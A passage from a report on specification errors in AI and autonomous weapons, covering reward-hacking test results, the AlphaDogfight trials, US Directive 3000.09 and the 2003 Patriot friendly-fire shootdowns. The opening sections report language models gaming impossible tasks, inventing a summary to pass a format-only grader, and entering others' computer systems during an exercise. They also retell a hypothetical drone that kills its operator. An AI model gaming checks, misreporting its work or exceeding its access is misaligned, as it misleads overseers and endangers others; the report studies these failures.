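| Impossible programming problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | Prompt against hacking | 20.0% |
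| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | Prompt against hacking | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | Prompt against hacking | 3.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 hacked the screen tasks more often when the prompt told it not to. Even when a prohibition works, whoever writes it has to know what to prohibit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit in each of their prompts, and they expect smaller effects in real use, where nobody knows all the exploits beforehand. A designer could forbid a drone to fly low over the village but overlook another way it could draw armed people into the open.

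### Does greater capability solve the problem?

Many of the older failures came from agents that could not have known what their designers wanted, so it is reasonable to hope that models that can understand this will fail less often. A model that understands the purpose of a patrol at least has the knowledge it needs to reject a policy of provoking villagers.

Some evidence supports this hope. Claude Mythos Preview hacked less than every earlier Claude model in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned (roughly, less likely to behave as its developers intend) than the company's more capable recent models.

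The model o3 produced a plan even though it could say that the plan went against the user's wishes. Skill helps a model find ways around a task as well as understand it. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Claude Mythos 5, a later and highly capable model, did worse than other Claude models on a related problem. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models entered other people's computer systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. In a later simulation of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared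 with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic found no single cause, but it thinks changes to training explain much of the improvement in the newer models. When it added more training exercises aimed at good behaviour, biased reasoning became less common. These results suggest that capability alone does not solve the problem and that training can reduce it. An army that buys such a model should therefore ask for measured rates of the problem on tasks like its own, since it cannot tell how the model will act from a high intelligence score or a fluent account of the commander's intent.

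### The dogfights and the rogue drone

The clearest military example of unexpected behaviour from reinforcement learning comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16 fighters run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight teams entered AI pilots in the finals in August 2020. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that Heron had used reinforcement learning.

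Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents, fired its gun and turned away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally forbid human pilots from facing each other head-on or coming within 500 feet. The rules prevent accidents and also reflect a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

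The simulator's built-in reward did not cover that danger. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the runner-up for Lockheed Martin, explain that it depended only on damage to the opponent. An aircraft did damage while its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate per second of

$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

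where $d$ is the distance between the aircraft in feet, from 500 to 3,000. A shot from 500 feet therefore did damage at five times the rate of one from 2,500 feet. Teams could add rewards of their own, so this formula may not fully explain Heron's tactic.

It is debatable whether this was specification gaming. The aim was to win a simulated gunfight, and Heron's agent won within the rules. An air force might accept the risk of debris for a cheap, uncrewed aircraft. If it wanted the aircraft back but trained the agent on damage alone, that would be a specification error. The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does. DeMay and colleagues, who helped to run the contest, warn more generally that extra rewards based on expert knowledge tend to encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game.

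In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference a more famous story, about a simulation that never took place. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade some of the strikes, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders to stop.

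The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, soon published a correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said, "We've never run that experiment."

The story is therefore no evidence of how any real drone behaves, though it illustrates how hard it is to fix a scoring system by adding one penalty at a time. A simulated drone could learn this behaviour only if somebody had built a simulation in which it could destroy the operator and the tower, and in which doing so cancelled the veto. Designers could remove the incentive by giving as many points for obeying a veto as for destroying a site. But the drone might then learn to propose forbidden targets, because a veto would be an easier way to earn the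 points.

### What carries over to weapons

Most weapons now in service did not learn their behaviour through rewards. Pope and colleagues wrote that autopilots and other flight-control software in use still followed fixed rules because people did not trust AI enough. A weapon with fixed rules can carry out a bad order literally, but it cannot discover a new way to raise a score because it does not search for one.

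The risk of learning the wrong goal extends beyond training by reward. Software that learns to recognise targets from labelled pictures may rely on a background or uniform that happened to appear in most of them. It may then fail in a new place for much the same reason that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

The rates from the language model tests do not transfer to weapons. Many of the tests involved programming, and in some the models could read or edit the code that scored them, which a drone in flight normally cannot do. METR judged the cheating it saw relatively benign because it was easy to notice. A villager's death in a remote area might be harder to notice, especially if the drone's software recorded him as a threat.

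In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. A language model agent in military planning software, asked to complete fifty target files by noon, could invent a missing building description in the same way, and an officer who checked only that every field was full would approve it.

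Reinforcement learning is also moving from simulators towards real aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes how DARPA's next programme tested machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The formal result applies directly to weapons trained this way, because no simple score is likely to match a commander's wishes across everything an aircraft can do. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it. For the patrol drone, validation would have to count dead villagers independently of the camera software, because a test that reused the training score would rank the most dangerous policy first.

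## Reviewing and testing a weapon before use: US Directive 3000.09

The makers of the patrol drone can test it, but someone in the army has to decide whether their evidence is good enough. The US military's main rules for that decision are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive covers the design, testing and field use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided missiles that can pick out their own targets. It does not cover mines, cyber tools, unarmed machines or anything else that is not a weapon system, so it probably excludes targeting software such as Maven.

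### What counts as a failure

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The 2012 version mentioned only operators and required actual damage. The revision therefore also counts shots that miss, and the commander's intent now matters as well as the operator's.

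By this yardstick, the child's death at the fuel base is an unintended engagement, even though the gun obeyed its order.

The directive defines failure as a loss of intended functionality, or a system's inability to "perform as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes includes human error, confusion between operator and machine, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors, cyber attacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list is open-ended but doesn't mention a wrong rule. A child running after a ball would probably fit best under "unanticipated situations". But an engineer who works down the list would mostly check for faulty parts, human mistakes and enemy action, and might never reread the curfew order.

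The 2023 text adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean never firing. That is reasonable, since a gun must sometimes fire to protect anything. But the directive gives no number for an acceptable level.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive is best known for requiring that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people take this to mean that a person must approve each shot. A Pentagon official repeated that reading in June 2026 in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

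The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in Directive 3000.09, which sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported.

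A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment here means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who chooses the spot for the sentry gun, sets its hours and switches it on could have exercised that judgment, even though nobody looks at the child before the gun fires.

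The official may have been right about current practice. Just Security knows of no report that the US has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly said that it has none. But the Pentagon could change that practice without amending the directive.

### Which weapons need senior approval

All covered weapons go through testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

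The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review. Here is how it would probably apply to some equipment for the fuel base.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people by itself | Yes | No exemption covers autonomous weapons that target people with lethal force |
| The same gun, built only to fire at targets a guard has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
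| Supervised gun that shoots down incoming rockets | No | It defends a base against fast attacks, and its targets are objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed supply truck from drones | No | The same exemption extends to uncrewed vehicles |
| Jammer that cuts hostile drones' radio links by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |

The exemptions make some sense, because a person has already chosen the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, and few civilian objects move like an incoming rocket. But they also cover many of the ways automated systems have helped kill the wrong people. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, yet a new system like it would probably be exempt because it defends bases and troops against missiles under an operator's supervision. The missiles that hit the school in Minab would not have needed senior review either, because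 they flew to locations that people had approved.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also relies on the operator to select targets carefully. A sentry gun stays exempt even if the guard approves every target it suggests after a glance at the screen. The directive does limit what the operator can select at once. A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a general class or a particular model of tank. An operator therefore can't approve "any armoured vehicle" and still call the weapon semi-autonomous.

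In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The Pentagon must now notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last, according to the text of the law held by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must also give the committees a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

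### Tests, controls and training

The directive requires both verification and validation. In engineering, verification means checking whether a system matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it does the job its users need. A sentry gun that fires at everyone who crosses a line, as specified, passes verification but ought to fail validation, because that is not the job its users need done.

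Testers must also try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must test it again after software changes. Before fielding, they must demonstrate that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears later. Somebody must also monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use. This last requirement would cover an autonomous weapon that drew on a target database like the one behind the Minab strike, so its owners would have to watch for outdated labels.

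Controls must be readily understandable to trained operators. They must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. They must also make sure that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy. These requirements would help a guard stop a gun that he could see was doing something wrong. They would help less when the gun displays a correct detection and a valid target, as it would with the child.

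### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", which is mostly fair. Some of the details do matter for specification errors.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Risk to people who are not targets | No separate item in the senior review | Officials check whether the target-selection logic accounts for it |
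| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons guarding crewed bases and vehicles, which could not select humans as targets | Supervised weapons against objects, including networked ones away from the base and ones guarding uncrewed vehicles |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on a drone must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Urgent waiver | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception |
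| AI | No specific requirements | Weapons must follow the Pentagon's AI principles, with tests of whether the AI is robust |

Two of the deletions are less serious than they look. The 2023 text still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, in a part the waiver does not mention. The rule about lost radio links also partly remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is a weapon intended to engage only targets an operator has selected.

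The 2023 revision also weakened the standard for testing and training, which were supposed to "ensure" that a weapon worked as anticipated in the 2012 version and are now supposed to give "sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more realistic, because tests cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave.

### Would the review catch the curfew order?

The new item about people who are not targets comes closest to a check for specification errors. Before development begins, the three officials must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it, including its "target selection and engagement logic", account for risks to non-targets in a way that fits what commanders and operators intend. An official who took this seriously would ask who besides raiders might cross a line next to a village at night, and would soon think of children.

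The officials review a type of gun, perhaps years before any commander installs one. The commander at the fuel base chooses the line, the curfew and the word "anyone" after that review. An approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially, but hardly any commander would think a new curfew meets that test. The officials therefore have to imagine a commander's intent, and they never see the order under which the gun kills the child.

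Testers can also miss the error because the directive requires them to show that a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements". Suppose those requirements make every person over the line after nine a valid target. If the gun fires at a child-sized dummy at twenty past nine, the testers will record a pass. Validation is supposed to prevent this, but it can only do so if somebody judges the result by the gun's purpose rather than its requirements.

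Suppose the commander has signed the faulty criteria and the gun has passed every test. After the child's death, investigators have to decide whether this was an unintended engagement. If they ask the commander, who never wanted her shot, they will conclude that it was. If they treat the signed criteria as the record of the commander's intent, they may conclude that the gun did what it was meant to do and that there was no failure to report. The approval that should have caught the error could then be used as evidence that there was no error. The directive doesn't specify where investigators should look for intent.

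Measuring failure against intent also falls short when the intent is bad. If a commander wants everyone over the line shot, including children, the child's death is not an unintended engagement. The only safeguards left are the legal review and the duty of everyone involved to follow the law of war. The legal review also happens before the commander writes the local order.

The Pentagon could close part of this gap by testing whether a weapon's rule matches what commanders want. In a hypothetical example, testers film 200 scenes at a mock fuel base, including some suggested by villagers, medics and soldiers who come back late from patrol. The gun follows its rule in all 200, which would earn it a perfect score on a conventional test. The testers then show the same scenes to several commanders who have not read the rule and ask what they would want the gun to do. In 14 scenes, the gun shoots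 when the commanders want it to hold fire. The directive allows a test like this but does not require one. Commanders would need to repeat it whenever they changed the local order, which could take a few hours with recorded scenes.

### What clean trials can prove

Even a test with the right pass mark can only limit how often a weapon might fail. Suppose that in each encounter a gun has the same chance $p$ of a wrong engagement, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

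$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in $3/n$ comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ trials would pass without a failure less than about 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong engagements this allows in a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
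| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Testing a gun in 3,000 trials without a mistake cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, although the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 wrong engagements in a million encounters. Twelve guns that each observe 230 people a day would reach a million encounters in a year. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in a few weeks, many within reach of Patriot batteries.

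Live trials are too slow to reach the bottom row, which would take 57 years at one trial every ten minutes, day and night. Simulation is much faster, but the bound then applies only to the simulated gun, and the simulator may never produce a hoe that looks like a rifle.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenes 100 times each, they record 3,000 trials. But a machine with fixed rules will do much the same thing each time it sees the same scene, so the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10.

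The most important assumption for specification errors is that the trials resemble the encounters the gun will have in use, but testers can only include conditions that somebody thought of. Suppose a villager crosses the line for an innocent reason in one encounter in 500, the gun shoots every time, and no trial includes such a case. The gun could pass 3,000 trials, or 3 million, and then shoot 2,000 villagers in a million encounters, twice as many as the formula seems to allow after 3,000 clean trials. More trials of the same kind would make the testers more confident but would not reduce the danger.

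Three hundred trials are still enough to expose most guns that fail one time in 20, and a single failure can reveal a problem that nobody had imagined. The bound is most useful for deciding how much to rely on the weapon after testing. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable for a gun on a deserted island that ten armed intruders approach each year, but not for a gun beside a village.

The Pentagon's testing system is under strain. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor, concluded that the department needs to update its testing policies to support its effort to field weapons faster. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. Under the directive, that office sets standards for realistic tests and judges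 whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards.

### Critics and defenders

Critics object that "appropriate" is too vague to enforce. The US government reasonably replies that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A supervisor has seconds to stop a gun that fires at rockets, whereas a commander can take hours over a strike on a building. But somebody needs to check how officials apply a flexible standard, and outsiders have little information for doing so. In DefenseScoop (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Secrecy about a weapon's weak points is understandable, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether officials have ever rejected a weapon because its criteria were wrong.

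The directive applies the Pentagon's AI guidelines to weapons, but there is some evidence that the Pentagon does not always follow them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by congressional auditors on military AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets. Officials told the auditors that the projects do not always closely follow the guidelines.

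Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. Even a perfect review would not resolve this concern, because the concern also applies to weapons that work as intended.

Horowitz defends the directive as written to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the military to put reliability first. The military has good reason to want reliable weapons, since its own soldiers stand near them. That incentive is weaker when the likely victims are foreign villagers, and it does little to prevent harm from a gun that reliably follows a bad order. Horowitz also thinks Congress could usefully pass a law that makes human decisions central to the use of force.

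A Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write the directive's review process into law, according to Liang. It would also require autonomous weapons to keep records of their target-selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These two measures could do more to address specification errors than another definition of judgment would. If a gun nearly shot a child at one base, commanders at other bases whose guns follow the same rule could find out. The House version of the bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote that summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

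### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in the memorandum NSPM-11 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. News coverage up to early December contains no report that the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 version is the latest publicly known. The Pentagon has to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and explain it, so lawmakers could learn of a new version before the public does.

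The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. Critics expect faster adoption to take priority over these safeguards. The privacy group EPIC titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, gave a practical reason for frequent revision when he said that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

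A yearly review could help with specification errors if officials compared the rules with what had gone wrong in the field. The memorandum's definitions do not encourage this comparison. The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour to pursue "a given set of objectives". The sentry gun meets both definitions because it performs as its order requires.

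Plans for a new military command may also change who reviews which weapons. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the command to both buy and operate drones and other robotic systems, and wants it established by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo that set the end of December for talks with Congress about the command's authority to buy equipment. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

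Nothing in these announcements exempts the command from the directive, which applies to every part of the department. But the arrangement could bring the people who want a weapon quickly closer to the people who test it, which could be a risk. It could also help, because a soldier who sees a gun misread an order could tell the engineers the same week. Rapid software changes will make the rule about substantial differences more important. If a weapon changes a little every week, each version may be too similar to the last to need a new senior review, even though the version in use after a year is very different from the one officials approved. Officials could avoid this by comparing each version with the one they approved, as the directive's wording implies.

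### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding limits instead of a review that each government runs for itself. In 2021 it proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision with the ability to intervene in time, and limits on the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them.

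The sentry gun shows why the proposal refers to a weapon's effects. The gun's mechanism is predictable, because it fires at every person who crosses the line after nine, but the commander cannot predict whom it will shoot, since that depends on who comes. A narrow reading of "unpredictable" would cover only machines that behave erratically, which would exclude the gun. On a reading that covers effects, the gun could be banned beside a busy village but not on an empty island. The ban on targeting people would prohibit it in both places, whatever its order said.

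Under the US directive, three officials could approve that gun if satisfied with its tests and safeguards. The US government does not support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That may be true of some weapons, and a ban on targeting people would give up any such benefit in exchange for certainty. The case for the ban is strongest where the criteria are hardest to write, such as those for surrender, injury and hostile intent. A weapon that can target only missiles or radar stations avoids most of those problems.

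Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The UN aimed for a binding agreement by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security wrote that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their core goals, partly because governments disagree about what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The group of government experts was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty there even if most countries want one.

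The convention deals with armed conflict, and the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so neither covers ordinary police work. A city police department that bought the sentry gun to guard a fuel depot would not need approval from the three Pentagon officials or have to meet the directive's testing requirements. State or local law might impose its own conditions. If it did not, the gun might shoot somebody before anyone outside the department reviewed its rule, and that first review could come from a court applying the *Graham* test.

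## Setting the operating mode: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

However carefully officials review a weapon, someone must still choose its operating mode each time an army uses it. The choice matters especially for defensive weapons, many of which Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several systems that can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot, including the Phalanx naval gun and the Patriot air defence system. Of these, Patriot has the best-documented accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and a third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

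### How Patriot reaches a shot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. An engagement goes through these steps:

1. The radar scans the sky, and the computer builds a track for each object, which is a running record of its position and movement.
2. The computer classifies the track, mainly by its flight path. The categories include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself.
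3. The battery sends the object a coded radio query. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that replies automatically, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF).
4. For a ballistic missile, the computer predicts the point of impact, so the crew can ignore a missile that will land in empty desert.
5. The crew add what they know from other sources. A battalion command centre compares tracks from several batteries and can give orders to the crews.
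6. The system waits for an operator's approval in semi-automatic mode, or fires by itself in automatic mode.

### A mode built for nuclear war

Hawley, the Army psychologist, asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said his company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's crew had permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle by itself.

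That made sense for Safeguard, which would have intercepted nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A country under nuclear attack would also accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its algorithms brittle in these conditions because they sort every track into a fixed category. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision short of stopping the shot.

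When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with the system and relied increasingly on automatic mode after the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, but he says his warnings had no effect.

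Patriot's best-known failure in the 1991 Gulf War had a different cause. A timing error built up in the software when the computer ran for a long time without a restart, and as a result a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, notes that technicians had already developed a patch. Correcting the code would have fixed that fault. The automatic mode had no such bug. It worked as designed, but its designers had not built it for the airspace in which it was used.

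Later tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army's air defence culture instead emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator instantly.

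The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributing causes found by a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, including the classification criteria. Programmers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat in Iraq.

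This is a clear specification error. The Army wanted its crews to shoot down missiles that were attacking them, but the criteria also covered a friendly aircraft coming in to land, much as "anyone" in the curfew order covered a child.

The missing IFF reply was probably due to a hardware fault. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's transponder before the engines started, and the board thought a power failure was the most likely reason it did not reply. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen may not have known. A correct encrypted reply would have prevented the classification and the shot.

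But the criteria made this fault much more dangerous, because they treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The sentry gun at the fuel base likewise treated silence as a sign of hostility when the patrol's beacon battery was flat. Silence is weak evidence of a threat when friendly aircraft are common and transponders unreliable. In a hypothetical case where transponders fail on 2% of 41,000 friendly flights and the enemy launches ten anti-radiation missiles, there would be 820 silent aircraft and ten silent missiles.

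Other information could have saved the Tornado. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concluded that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed.

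The British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The inquiry's board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained the crew to engage early.

In the British account, the crew made the final decision to launch the missile, but their approval added little protection because they had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. CNA (2018), a report from an American military research centre, argues more broadly against relying on the person who fires. It found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and it recommends doing more to prevent such errors before anyone has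 to make a rushed decision. For the Tornado, that would have meant narrowing the criteria, loading the codes and routing returning aircraft away from the batteries.

US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to keep a crew from shooting a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

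### The F-16

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, AP reported. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site, so this time the error was human. A radar lock serves as a sign that an enemy is about to shoot, but in this war it could also come from a friendly battery.

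The missile was an anti-radiation missile, and the other battery's computer had misclassified the Tornado as this kind of weapon. The real missile damaged an Army radar, whereas the misclassification led to the deaths of the Tornado's two crew members. This one case suggests that a crew protecting only its own battery can sometimes risk waiting longer than one protecting a camp full of soldiers. It does not show that batteries should never defend themselves, since another anti-radiation missile could easily have killed a Patriot crew.

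### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a further check before any shot. Semi-automatic mode would have provided one, but it offered too little computer support against ballistic missiles. Some units therefore stayed in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby. The system could track and classify a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

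The new procedure made the effect of an order about the launchers depend on the mode:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | The system waits for an operator to authorise a shot |
| Automatic | No shot | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back from a bombing raid over Iraq. Near Karbala, one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command centre marked it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported that the missile was heading for its position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

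There was no missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars working close together could produce "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. Agreement between batteries was therefore poor evidence of a missile, because several radars following one F/A-18 could have created the track that their crews took as confirmation.

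The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director wanted to prepare for a possible shot. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot under pressure. His order removed the only thing stopping the system from firing. The first available launcher fired, and White was killed. Hawley thinks the interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

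A gunner told to load a gun waits for a separate order to fire. The Patriot crew also received an order to prepare, but when they carried it out, the system fired, as its settings required. The false track was a technical fault, but the order was a specification error because the officer wanted the system made ready and the combined settings specified an attack.

Other accounts of the order differ. According to the Washington Post's report on the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to a 2019 CNA report quoted by Brookings, an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without independently checking it. If either account is right, people intended the shot and the main error was misidentification. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot unit, supports Hawley in *Blue On Blue* (2004). His unnamed sources said that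 the order to the launchers in effect "cocked the gun" and started an automatic launch. Hawley's version seems the most likely, because he explains the settings in detail and his team read the inquiry documents. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, so nobody can replay the events to settle the question.

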